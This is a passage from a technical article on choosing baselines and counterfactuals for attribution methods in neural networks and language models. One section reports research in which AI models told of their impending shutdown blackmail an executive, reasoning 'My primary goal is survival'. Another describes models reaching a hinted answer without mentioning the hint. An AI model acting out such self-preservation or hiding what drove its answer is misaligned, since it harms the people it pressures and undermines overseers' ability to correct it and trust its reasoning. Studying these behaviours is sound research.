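The main conclusion holds under both zero and mean ablation. Circuits made of neurons are specific to their task, while circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks mostly are not. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops under the two ablations correlated at 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks, and at 0.86 and 0.80 for neurons. Individual results changed more. For example, the gap for EAP-IG neurons in Llama-3.2-3B rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points. The check covers only these two ablations, and it removes the circuit instead of keeping it. *Through the Looking Glass* also found close agreement in this kind of test.

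### Scores that don't add up across layers

Integrated gradients can also score how much one layer contributes to the next, which requires a baseline for every layer. The scores fail to add up if a layer's baseline is not its response to the previous layer's baseline. Apollo Research notes that this is often the case with layer means, which otherwise seem a natural choice.

The ReLU example shows the problem if y is an activation in one layer and ReLU(1 + y) is an activation in the next. Their means are 1 and 2.5, but setting y to its mean makes the second activation 2. On a prompt with y = 4, the second activation is 5, which is 2.5 above its mean. By completeness, the first layer's scores add up to 5 − 2 = 3, which is 0.5 more than the second activation's distance from its mean.

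Zero baselines can fail in the same way. With y = 0, the second activation is 1, so the scores add up to 4 instead of 5. Treating the constant 1 as another activation, with its own baseline of zero, fixes this example but doesn't help with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function whose value at zero is one half. The Apollo researchers say they have no principled way to choose the baseline. Their method of combining scores over many examples, the root mean square, doesn't preserve completeness anyway.

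The sums do agree if every layer's baseline comes from running the same reference prompt through the network, because each layer's baseline is then computed from the previous layer's. They also agree if researchers compute the scores separately for many reference prompts and average them. In the example, the scores add up to 5 against a prompt with y = −2 and to 0 against one with y = 4. These two sums average 2.5, which is the distance of the second activation from its mean.

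## What is the alternative when the model reads and writes text?

Running one reference prompt through a network gives every layer a matching baseline, but someone still has to write the prompt, and there is no obvious way to represent absence in text. A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists five common baselines: embeddings of all zeros, padding tokens (filler), mask tokens, the average embedding and random text.

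An embedding of all zeros usually corresponds to no word. A mask token represents a missing word in a model trained to fill in masked words, but most models that write text from left to right were never trained with one. Deleting a word can leave an odd sentence or, worse, a normal one with a different meaning. Deleting "not" from "The scan does not show a tumor" leaves a fluent sentence that states the opposite, so the score for "not" measures the effect of reversing the claim rather than the effect of removing information.

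Another difficulty is that a language model writes its answer one token at a time and reads each token back as input. A small edit to the prompt can therefore change the first word of the answer, which can change everything after it. Models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so even the same prompt can produce two different answers.

Removal works best for text that isn't essential to the prompt. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) studied extra information given with a question, such as a user's suggested answer. They count a suggestion as influential if the model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is in the prompt, but in at most one of four new answers without it. They count it as not influential if the model rejects it, or gives the suggested answer in at least three of the four without it. They don't score other cases.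 Eleven leading models had to state what their answers relied on, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.50 to 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50.

Four answers are a small sample for a borderline case. Suppose a model gives the suggested answer when the suggestion is present, but would also give it half of the time without the suggestion. The test then classifies the suggestion as influential 31 percent of the time and as not influential another 31 percent.

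### Edited prompts

A patient's gender is harder to leave out because it appears in pronouns and nouns throughout a description. Researchers therefore usually replace it and compare the model's answers, a method called counterfactual prompting.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped all the gendered words in 919 medical exam questions in which gender should not affect the diagnosis. A reasoning model with 8 billion parameters changed its answer to 14.9 percent of the questions. When the researchers instead reworded one sentence of each question, keeping its meaning, the model changed 14.1 percent of its answers, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without this second comparison, the first rate would look like evidence of gender bias. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4 and 6.0 percent, a small but significant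 difference.

One edit to a prompt makes several changes at once. Replacing "he" with "she" changes the patient's gender, but it also changes which words appear and how often, and the model may respond to any of these changes. There are also many ways to make the same change, such as swapping every pronoun or adding the line "patient gender: female". In causal inference, a treatment that comes in several versions has a single well-defined effect only if all the versions have the same effect. Edits to a prompt can't be relied on to meet this condition.

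Yang and colleagues therefore compare the edit they are studying with harmless edits, much as a drug trial compares a drug with a placebo. They measure what fraction of the tokens the gender swap changed, then have another language model paraphrase the prompt while changing about the same fraction. They match the fractions because larger rewordings change more answers. A model changed 6 percent of its answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home when paraphrases changed 5 percent of the tokens, and 14 percent when they changed 60 percent.

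Yang and colleagues call these paraphrases a baseline, but they are a control, which shows how much the answers vary when nothing relevant has changed. Unlike the baselines of integrated gradients or the Shapley value, they don't represent the absence of anything, because a paraphrased question still describes a patient of the same gender. The alternative to the original prompt is the one with the gender swapped. A study may need both a baseline and a control.

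### What survives the control

An earlier study, MedPerturb, reported that changes in patients' gender and writing style affect language models more than they affect human experts. Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 patient descriptions, three yes-or-no questions about care and two Llama models. They swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language such as exclamations. They compared the effect of each change with that of the matched paraphrases on five measures, which made 120 tests. Only 5 were significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model.

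These 120 tests amount to only 24 separate comparisons, because the five measures describe the same answers, and the 5 significant results come from two of those comparisons. With 100 descriptions and a strict threshold, the tests could also miss modest effects. Some paraphrases may change the meaning slightly, which would make the control too demanding. Yang and colleagues therefore interpret a null result as an effect no larger than that of rewording, which is a weaker claim than that there is no effect.

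The test can detect strong effects. When the patient's gender was swapped, the two models changed 87 and 96 percent of their answers to "Is this patient male?" The test also detected bias where researchers expected it, in a task where two other models read thousands of short biographies and chose whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's subject from a man to a woman lowered the odds the models assigned to "professor" by about 40 percent. In the larger model, though, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually too confident for a shift of this size to change its choice.

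The bias was easy to detect because the researchers measured its direction. Paraphrases raise the odds of "professor" for some biographies and lower them for others, so their effects tend to cancel in an average, while a gender bias shifts the odds in the same direction each time. Cancellation hid the effect of the hour in the bicycle model, but here it removes noise. A flip rate does not measure direction, so the similar rates on the medical questions do not rule out a consistent bias, such as one towards milder diagnoses for women.

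### Resampling a sentence of reasoning

Many language models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and researchers want to know which sentences affect the answer. One older method interrupts the reasoning after each sentence and forces the model to answer. This can underrate an early sentence if the answer also depends on a step that the model always writes later.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish its reasoning instead. To score a sentence S, they proceed as follows:

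1. They cut the reasoning just before S and have the model continue to a final answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence T.
2. They keep S in place and have the model continue from there 100 times.
3. They discard the continuations from step 1 in which T means roughly the same as S.
4. They compare the final answers in the two sets.

The score is

importance(S) = D[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)]

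Here A′ is the final answer after a replacement, A is the final answer after S, and T ≉ S means that sentences T and S differ in meaning. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q, it is the sum of P(a) × log(P(a)/Q(a)) over all answers a, which is zero if P and Q are identical. Two sentences count as different in meaning if the similarity between their embeddings is below the median for the dataset, which is about 0.8.

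Suppose the model answers "19" in 80 percent of the continuations with S and in 40 percent of those where a different sentence replaces S, and answers "20" in the rest. The importance of S is then about 0.38. If half of the new sentences repeated S and the program kept them, "19" would make up 60 percent of the answers after resampling, and the importance would fall to about 0.10.

This method averages over a reference distribution of sentences the model itself could have written at that point, so the replacements fit the preceding text, unlike a masked word. But if the model writes S almost every time, few replacements pass the filter, and those that do are the model's least typical choices.

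Bogdan and colleagues applied the method to 20 chains of reasoning from a 14-billion-parameter model. The chains averaged 144 sentences and came from ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25 to 75 percent of the time. Sentences that made a plan, or expressed doubt and went back over earlier steps, were more important than sentences that calculated or recalled facts. Calculations had ranked highest when the model was forced to answer immediately. The two rankings are compatible if a plan largely determines the calculations that follow it.

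One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The proportion of correct continuations fell steadily from the sixth sentence to the twelfth, then rose sharply at the thirteenth, where the model generated a plan to convert the number to decimal first. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal the importance of this sentence, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

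As a check, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Perfect agreement was unlikely because blocking attention measures only direct effects and puts the model in conditions that did not occur in training.

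### Ideas that return

Replacing a sentence doesn't necessarily remove its idea, because the model may write the same thing later. The sentence's measured importance is then low even if the idea is essential. Similarly, components inside a network can compensate for an ablated layer.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, deal with this by resampling repeatedly. After replacing a sentence, their program searches the new text for the closest match to the old one. If the match is close enough, the program resamples from there, and it continues until the idea stays away or it reaches a limit. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. The revised importance score uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

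importance⁺⁺(S) = D[p(A′ | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A)]

They used it to study a test in which an AI model reads that a company is about to shut it down and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail, and their reasoning often includes sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Across four models, these self-preservation statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type of sentence, and their revised importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Planning sentences scored higher on the revised measure, whereas the original measure had given all types similar scores.

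Planning scores high partly because of how the score is defined. A model can hardly blackmail someone without first writing something that resembles a plan to do so. If we keep only the continuations without such a sentence, most of them will therefore contain no blackmail.

The low score for self-preservation is more informative, but it concerns only the written statements. Every continuation starts from the same prompt, which includes the shutdown, so the reason to resist is present whether or not the model states it. Macar and colleagues also caution that the model's internal processing may not match what it writes.

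### Sentences from elsewhere

A researcher can write the alternative instead of letting the model supply it. Macar and colleagues compared the two approaches by inserting sentences that might discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from another run of the same model had close to zero effect on the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the intended meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail.

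The model continued as if nothing had happened after 11 percent of its own sentences, compared with 24 to 28 percent of the others. The model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit its surroundings, which is the textual equivalent of an off-distribution input. But a resampled sentence can also be more specific to the situation than a general remark such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fitting the context from the effect of being more relevant.

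An experiment can also move text between prompts deliberately. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, for example that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 chains of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed the first few sentences of each chain after the same question without the hint, and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they transferred, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump. The hint had influenced many small choices, so replacing any single sentence would reveal only part of its effect.

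### Keeping the sampling noise fixed

All these methods sample new continuations, which differ from the original text partly by chance. Another approach is to keep the randomness in sampling fixed and work out what the model would have written if one thing had been different.

To make this possible, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, separate the model's preferences from the randomness. At each position, the model gives every token w a logit ℓ(w). A program adds a random number u(w) to each logit and chooses the token with the highest total:

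next token = the w that maximises ℓ(w) + u(w)

If the random numbers come from a particular bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, this procedure selects every token with exactly the probability the model gives it. To generate a counterfactual, the program changes the model or the prompt, recalculates the logits and reuses the same random numbers. Here is an example with three possible tokens:

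| Token | Noise | Original logit | Original total | New logit | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sea | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| sky | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| land | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The model originally wrote "sea" and would have written "sky" after the change.

If the program saved the random numbers it used to choose each token, there is exactly one counterfactual text. Usually only the text is saved. In that case, Ravfogel and colleagues draw random numbers from those that would have produced the observed tokens. Different draws can give different counterfactuals, so even this method may produce a distribution of alternatives.

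Reusing the noise makes small effects much easier to see. Suppose a model answers "yes" 50 percent of the time on one prompt and 52 percent on another. With separate random draws, the two answers differ half the time, almost entirely by chance. With shared noise, they differ only 2 percent of the time, and every difference is due to the prompt.

The researchers used this to look for side effects of editing a model's knowledge. They changed the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019, and generated counterfactuals for texts on unrelated topics. The edit should not have affected these texts, but the typical counterfactual differed from its original by 10 to 15 percent, measured by the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. They also tested 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. The museum moved to Rome in 54.6 percent of the counterfactuals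 and stayed in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed. In one text, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope. Changing one token changes the logits for all later tokens, so differences accumulate even when the noise is the same.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method for changes to the text itself. For example, the method can generate how a story about Captain Lyra would have continued if the model had named her Captain Maeve. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the recovered noise to adjust how closely a new version of a student's writing follows the original.

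### When to draw again

Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that none of this machinery is necessary for a counterfactual. To find out what a model might have written in response to another prompt, one can simply run it on that prompt. In symbols, if the model produced y from prompt x, the probability of output y* under a different prompt x* is

P*(y* | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

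The formula does not use the original output. Beckers treats the choice of each token as truly random, so observing one run reveals only how that run turned out. Every later token depends on the whole prompt, so changing the prompt means a new random choice at every position.

On this view, the fixed-noise method adds a preference for outputs close to the original. Suppose a model picks a number from 1 to 1,000, with every number equally likely under either of two prompts, and it picks 1 under the first. With fixed noise, it would certainly have picked 1 under the second prompt too, whereas with a new draw the probability of picking 1 is one in a thousand.

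The result also depends on the type of noise. In an example Beckers discusses, three possible answers have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the original prompt and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 under the new one. The model gave the second answer, which the new prompt rules out. New draws give the first and third answers with probabilities 0.40 and 0.60, but Gumbel noise gives 0.35 and 0.65. Nothing about the original answer justifies this shift. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other noise models would fit the same probabilities and give different counterfactuals. They defend theirs mainly on the grounds that it is simple and has long been used in research on how people make choices.

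Beckers concludes that shared noise and new draws suit different purposes. Shared noise helps when comparing several models, because differences show up with fewer samples. It is a poor choice when searching for a small change to the prompt that produces a clearly different answer, because it favours similar answers. New draws also work with commercial models whose sampling process is hidden.

The two methods agree on how often an edit leads to a given answer, because both give each output the probability P(y* | x*) when averaged over all the noise that could have occurred. They disagree about what would have happened in the observed run, so their disagreement matters more for a single text than for a general tendency.

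Neither method separates a patient's gender from the words that express it. Yang and colleagues tested this by drawing ten answers to each medical prompt. In 14 of their 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the output changed by more than sampling noise alone would explain. In 12 of those 14, the change was not clearly larger than the change from paraphrasing the prompt. Fixing the noise removes one source of accidental differences, but a study of edited prompts still needs to control for wording.

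### Declaring what the scores explain

With so many possible comparisons, a set of scores for a text means little until the researcher says what was compared. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, proposes declaring five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the score, such as the log-probability of one token
- the conditioning, or what stays fixed
- the output to be explained, such as one token or the whole answer
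- the process that generates the text, which for some models is gradual refinement of a whole passage instead of writing from left to right
- the eligible features, which are the parts that can receive credit

Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and we want to explain "noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, much of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help to predict the next one. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, it goes mainly to "black". Both attributions are correct, but a translator checking where "noir" came from needs the second.

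Nguyen measured this on 120 factual questions. When all earlier tokens could receive attribution, the model's own words received 29 percent and the question 25 percent. Concluding from this that the question mattered less would be what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could make the same mistake. High scores for the preceding words of the summary don't show that the source document played no part, since the document may have influenced those words too.

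The contract also distinguishes two ways to test the effect of changing a prompt. A researcher can keep the original answer and calculate how probable it is under the new prompt, or let the model write a new answer. If the model would now express the same fact in different words, the first test shows a large effect and the second shows almost none. The result also depends on what is held fixed. In the experiment with hints, removing the hint from the prompt may barely change the final answer if the reasoning is kept, because the hint has already influenced that reasoning.

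The five items don't include the baseline. Nguyen's experiments use integrated gradients with all-zero embeddings as the baseline. Another researcher could declare the same five items, start from the average embedding and get different scores. Sarpong and Commey's checklist does include the baseline, so a report on a language model would need both the five items and the checklist.

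## How much computation does each choice need?

Depending on the method, one explanation can take fifty runs of the model or a hundred million. The basic unit of computation is an evaluation, which means running the model once on one input. Gradient methods also need a backward pass, which works back from the output to find the gradient for every feature at once. For a neural network, an evaluation with a backward pass typically takes about three times as long as an evaluation alone.

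### One baseline

Computing exact baseline Shapley values requires the model's output for every subset of features, so n features require 2ⁿ evaluations. Twenty features require 1,048,576 evaluations, and a small image with a few hundred pixels would require more than any computer could perform.

Most programs therefore sample random orders instead of checking every group. One order takes about n evaluations and gives one marginal contribution for each feature. The average over many orders approaches the Shapley value. Completeness holds after the first order, so a correct sum doesn't show that the program has sampled enough orders.

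With integrated gradients, the number of gradients doesn't depend on the number of features. A program approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at evenly spaced points on the line from baseline to input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500 points. The scores then add up only approximately to the difference between the outputs at the input and the baseline, so the gap is a useful check. If the gap is large compared with the output, the program can start again with more points. A small gap doesn't guarantee that each score is accurate, since errors in different features can cancel.

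### Many baselines without the full product

Calculating a separate attribution for each baseline multiplies the computation by the number of baselines. The table shows the computation needed for a model with 20 features and 100 baselines. The first two columns of counts assume 100 orders or 50 points for each baseline.

| Method | One baseline | 100 baselines, each in full | 100 baselines, one random draw each |
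|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley | 1,048,576 evaluations | about 105 million evaluations | – |
| Sampled orders | about 2,000 evaluations | about 200,000 evaluations | about 2,000 evaluations |
| Gradients along the line | 50 gradients | 5,000 gradients | 100 gradients |

The methods in the last column avoid the full product by sampling baselines together with points or orders. Expected gradients pairs each baseline with one random point on its line. For Shapley scores, Merrick and Taly pair each baseline with its own random sample of orders, which can be a single order. They show that the average over these pairs is correct in expectation, provided the orders are sampled independently of the baselines.

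One order per baseline gives a poor estimate of that baseline's scores, but it is the best way to spend a fixed budget on the overall mean. Let B be the variance of a feature's score between baselines, and W the variance between orders for a typical baseline. With N baselines and m orders for each, the variance of the estimated mean is

(B + W/m) / N

If the program can afford T orders in total, then N = T/m and the variance becomes

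(mB + W) / T

For a fixed total number of orders, the variance of the estimate is smallest when each baseline is used with only one order (m = 1). Suppose the variance between baselines, B, equals the variance between orders for the same baseline, W, and the budget is 1,000 orders. Using 100 baselines with ten orders each gives a variance 5.5 times as large as using 1,000 baselines with one order each. This calculation assumes that obtaining a new baseline takes no computation, which is roughly true of records in a dataset but not of counterfactuals that a generator has to produce.

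Saving computation this way also makes the spread of the scores mix two sources of variation, as with expected gradients, so the program can't reliably sort the comparisons into groups. Seeing the groups requires accurate scores against each baseline. This is practical for a model with five features, like the one that predicts bicycle rentals, because exact scores take only 32 evaluations per baseline.

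### How many baselines are enough?

An average over sampled baselines has a sampling error, which Merrick and Taly measure with an ordinary confidence interval. If N baselines give a feature scores with a standard deviation of s, the 95 percent interval is

mean score ± 1.96 × s / √N

The same formula works when the program pairs each baseline with one random order. The standard deviation then includes the variation between orders, and calculating it takes no extra evaluations.

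Because of the square root, halving the width of the interval takes four times as many baselines, and reducing it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many. In the bicycle example, the hour's mean score with 100 baselines was −10 rentals, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1, so the mean from the smaller sample had the wrong sign.

These widths fit the formula. The test set covers the hours of 2012, so it has up to 88 times as many baselines as the sample. Dividing the first width, 51, by the square root of 88 gives 5.4, close to the reported 5.1. The first interval implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. Estimating the mean to within one rental would take about 65,000 baselines, or more than seven years of hourly records.

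Merrick and Taly note that the official version of KernelSHAP, a widely used program, gave a warning if the user supplied more than 100 baselines, so a hundred is not unusually small. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model to the outputs for sampled groups of features. Merrick and Taly knew of no proof that this estimate is correct on average, so applying their interval to it requires an extra assumption.

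The interval covers only sampling error. Exact scores from a fixed baseline have an interval of zero width, even if the baseline is unrealistic, such as a blood sugar of zero.

Expected gradients needs more samples than integrated gradients to converge. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compared the two at 500 samples. The integrated gradients scores had settled at the right total, while the expected gradients scores were further from satisfying completeness. One reason is that integrated gradients spaces its points evenly along one line, while expected gradients picks both the line and the point at random.

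Choosing points at random adds sampling error even with a single baseline, as the multiplying model, x₁ × x₂, shows. With the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the gradient for feature 1 at position α on the line is α. Two evenly spaced points, at 0.25 and 0.75, give the exact average, 0.5, while a hundred random points leave a standard error of about 0.03. However, 500 samples of expected gradients cover 500 baselines, and using 500 points for each of those baselines would take 250,000 gradients.

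### When exact scores are out of reach

The sampling error would disappear if a program could compute the scores exactly without checking every group of features. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) worked out when this is possible in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. They also identified cases that are NP-hard, for which computer scientists widely believe no polynomial-time method exists.

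Exact scores take polynomial time to compute for decision trees, linear models and ensembles of trees that predict a number, whether the comparison is one baseline or an average over a dataset with independent draws. Computing conditional Shapley scores for the same models and dataset is NP-hard.

A single tree shows how a program can avoid checking every group. Each leaf has a requirement for every feature on the path that leads to it. Suppose only the explained input meets the requirements for a of these features, and only the baseline meets them for b others. The model reaches the leaf exactly when the first set is present and the second is absent. The Shapley formula then simplifies, and for a leaf with value c the scores are

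c × (a − 1)! b! / (a + b)! for each feature that must be present

−c × a! (b − 1)! / (a + b)! for each feature that must be absent

A leaf contributes nothing if the input and the baseline both fail the same requirement for reaching it. The program sums the scores over all leaves and trees, then averages over the baselines. This shortcut doesn't work for conditional Shapley because the distribution of the absent features changes with each group of present features.

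Marzouk and colleagues also extend the polynomial-time result from datasets to hidden Markov models, which describe sequences that depend on unobserved states. A program can therefore compute an exact average over some distributions that no finite list of baselines would cover.

When an ensemble of trees takes a majority vote, however, exact scores are NP-hard to compute even with one baseline. The proof uses logical formulas made of clauses such as "A or B or not C". It is NP-hard to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables satisfies every clause. For a formula with m clauses, the proof builds m trees, each of which votes yes if its clause is true and an extra switch feature is on. It then adds m − 1 trees that always vote no, so yes wins only if the switch is on and all m clauses are true.

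If the explained input is all ones and the baseline all zeros, each group of present features corresponds to one assignment of true and false to the formula's variables. The switch gets a positive score if some assignment satisfies the formula, and a score of 0 otherwise. A fast way to compute that score would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the formula can be satisfied. If an ensemble averages its trees' outputs instead of counting votes, its attribution scores are the averages of the separate trees' scores, so the problem stays easy. Users can often get this easier problem by explaining the ensemble's average output instead of its final decision.

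Scores for neural networks are also hard to compute with one baseline. For networks with sigmoid units, the proof uses a vote in which people have different numbers of votes. Deciding whether a particular voter can ever change the result is hard, and a network can imitate the vote closely enough for that voter's score to reveal the answer. Averaging over a dataset can't be easier in general, since a dataset with only one record amounts to a single baseline.

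These results concern exact scores and the worst cases within each class of models. A particular network may be easy to explain, and approximate scores may be easy to get even when exact ones aren't. Marzouk and colleagues leave approximation to future work, but sampling orders already works for any model whose output lies between 0 and 1. Each marginal contribution then lies between -1 and 1, so the average over 10,000 sampled orders has a standard error of at most 0.01, however many features the model has.

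Sampling orders is precise enough to rank features whose scores clearly differ, but it can't prove that a score is zero. Suppose the formula in the proof has 20 variables and is satisfied by only one assignment, which makes ten of them true. The switch's score is then about one in 3.9 million, and an estimate from 10,000 sampled orders would almost certainly be 0. Hardness therefore matters more to an auditor who needs a guarantee that a model never uses a feature than to someone who wants to know which features matter most.

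Sampled orders also work for conditional Shapley on a dataset, because a program can quickly find the records that match any one group of features. In practice, modelling the conditional distribution when few records match takes more computation. This method took six hours in the leukaemia experiment.

### Training a network to give the scores

A company that explains every prediction may prefer to do most of the computation in advance by training a second network, called an explainer, to produce all the scores for an input in one pass. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) does this for networks that predict physical quantities such as heat or the flow of air around a cylinder. At each training step, the program sets a random group of input regions to the baseline and runs the model. It then adjusts the explainer so that the scores of the remaining regions add up more closely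 to the change in output.

Training the explainer took between 3 and 9 hours on one processor. The explainer needed fewer evaluations than the sampling methods, including those used in training, only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the problem and the method. The researchers acknowledge that few people outside industry need that many explanations of a model that stays the same.

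On the problems where integrated gradients matched the explainer's accuracy, it took 1.5 to 1.9 times as long per explanation but needed no training. On two other problems it never matched the explainer, however many points it used. It also failed when the researchers replaced the model's numerical output with a yes-or-no result. The gradient of such a result is zero almost everywhere, so every region scored 0.

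A trained explainer works only for the baseline it was trained with, because every training step uses that baseline. Stiller and colleagues trained separate explainers for a baseline of zeros and for one that sets each region to the input's own average. They also estimated the scores for each baseline directly, with 300,000 evaluations per explanation. At the finest resolution, the typical correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.24 on one problem and −0.02 on another, so an explainer trained for one baseline would have been useless for the other.

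An explainer could in principle learn an average over many baselines if the program drew a new baseline at each training step. But a lender who compares a borrower with all applicants and then with only the accepted ones would still have to train two explainers.

### Comparing every pair of components

Inside a network, the method that needs less computation depends on how many effects a researcher wants to measure. Replacing one activation with its baseline value takes one evaluation, whereas integrated gradients needs a gradient at each sampled point on the line from the baseline to the actual value. A commenter on Apollo Research's post asked whether this makes integrated gradients strictly slower.

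According to the replies, ablating each connection between two neighbouring layers of d components separately, and measuring the effect on the network's final error, takes d² evaluations. Integrated gradients needs d gradients for each point, because each gradient covers all the components in the earlier layer. With 1,000 components and 50 points, ablation takes 1,000,000 evaluations and integrated gradients takes 50,000 gradients.

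The advantage depends on what the researcher measures. A researcher who only wants to see how the next layer's activations change can ablate each component in the earlier layer once and record all the changes together. That takes 1,000 evaluations, far fewer than the gradients. In either case, averaging over several replacement values multiplies the count. McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation, which would turn a million evaluations into 15 million.

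### Generating the alternatives

Generating a counterfactual baseline can take longer than computing the scores. Geiger and colleagues name generation time as the main limitation of their healthy-looking baselines for medical images. They measured it on a single graphics processor, and the ranges below cover their three datasets.

| Generator | Training | One counterfactual | 50 counterfactuals |
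|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 28 to 65 minutes | 0.06 to 2.4 seconds | 0.07 to 2.5 seconds |
| Diffusion model | 11 to 41 hours | 0.09 to 0.74 seconds | 3.8 to 32 seconds |

With the autoencoder, 50 counterfactuals take hardly longer than one, because the slow search for a latent code happens only once. With the diffusion model, 50 take more than 40 times as long as one, or about two and a half hours for the 277 brain scans in the study. The extra images helped little here, since averaging hardly changed the share of attribution outside the diseased region.

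Text takes even more computation, because a language model has to write each alternative one token at a time. Bogdan and colleagues use 200 continuations to score one sentence of reasoning, 100 that start just before the sentence and 100 that start just after it. The second 100 can be reused as the continuations that start just before the next sentence, so each additional sentence needs only 100 new ones.

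The chains of reasoning in the study averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Resampling at every sentence would take about 14,400 continuations per chain. If each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, the model has to write some 30 million tokens, or 7,200 times the length of the original. The researchers analysed only the sentences before the answer settled, which they defined as the point after which more than 98 percent of continuations agree. Resampling only those sentences would take less computation.

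Two other methods that were tested need much less computation. Forcing the model to answer immediately also takes 100 samples per sentence, but each is only a few tokens long. Blocking attention to a sentence takes one more pass over the existing chain and generates no new text.

Even 100 continuations give only a rough estimate. If half of them reach a certain answer, the 95 percent interval for that proportion is 40 to 60 percent. If only 50 remain after the program discards those whose new sentence means the same as the old one, the interval widens to 36 to 64 percent. Detecting a sentence that shifts the proportion by a few percentage points would take thousands of continuations at that position.

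## Can experiments show which baseline is best?

Averaging over many baselines is worth the extra computation only if it gives better scores, so researchers need a way to measure score quality. The most common measures are the deletion and insertion tests. Deletion removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one, so a low average output is good. Insertion starts with every feature removed and restores them in the same order, so a high average output is good.

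Both tests must replace the removed features with something, and that replacement is itself a baseline that somebody has to choose.

### The test favours its own baseline

A linear model shows what this choice does. If feature i has the weight wᵢ and the test replaces its value xᵢ with rᵢ, the output falls by

wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

The best deletion result comes from removing the features with the largest falls in the model's output first. The formula for a feature's fall is also the score that integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give it when they use the test's baseline, r. With that baseline, both methods therefore always get the best possible result.

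For the model x₁ + x₂ and the input (5, 4), a zero baseline gives the features scores of 5 and 4. If the average input in the dataset is (4, 1), using it as the baseline gives scores of 1 and 3, which reverses the ranking. The table shows the sum of the outputs after the first and second removals, and a lower sum is better.

| Ranking from | Removed first | Test replaces with zero | Test replaces with the average |
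|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | Feature 1 | 4 | 13 |
| Average baseline | Feature 2 | 5 | 11 |

Each baseline performs best on the test that fills in its own values. If the test fills in values drawn at random from the dataset, expected gradients over the same dataset and the single average baseline tie for best on average, because they give the same attribution scores for a linear model.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that when the test replaces features with zero, the best possible score for a linear model goes to methods that rank features by weight times value, including integrated gradients with a zero baseline. They conclude that methods that rank by the gradient alone score best when the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1.

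The second half of the proof has a sign error. The noise averages 0.5, so adding it to a feature with a positive weight raises the expected output. For the model 3x₁ + x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient ranks feature 1 first. Adding noise in that order gives expected outputs of 5.5 and then 6, while starting with feature 2 gives 4.5 and then 6. Lower outputs mean a better deletion score, so the gradient ranking scores worst and the reverse ranking scores best. The broader conclusion still holds, because the best ranking depends on the replacement.

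### Deletion and insertion on real networks

Picard and colleagues then tested more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet50, an image network, with 11 replacements, including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed greatly with the replacement. The insertion rankings were much more stable, but that alone may not make insertion the better test.

The researchers found a less favorable explanation for this stability. They measured how unfamiliar each altered image was by the distance between the network's internal response to it and the closest response to a training image. About 80 percent of the insertion score came from off-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly familiar. Insertion starts with none of the original image, so methods score higher when they bring the network back to familiar images sooner.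 An earlier study had proposed subtracting one score from the other as a remedy, but the resulting rankings still depended on the replacement.

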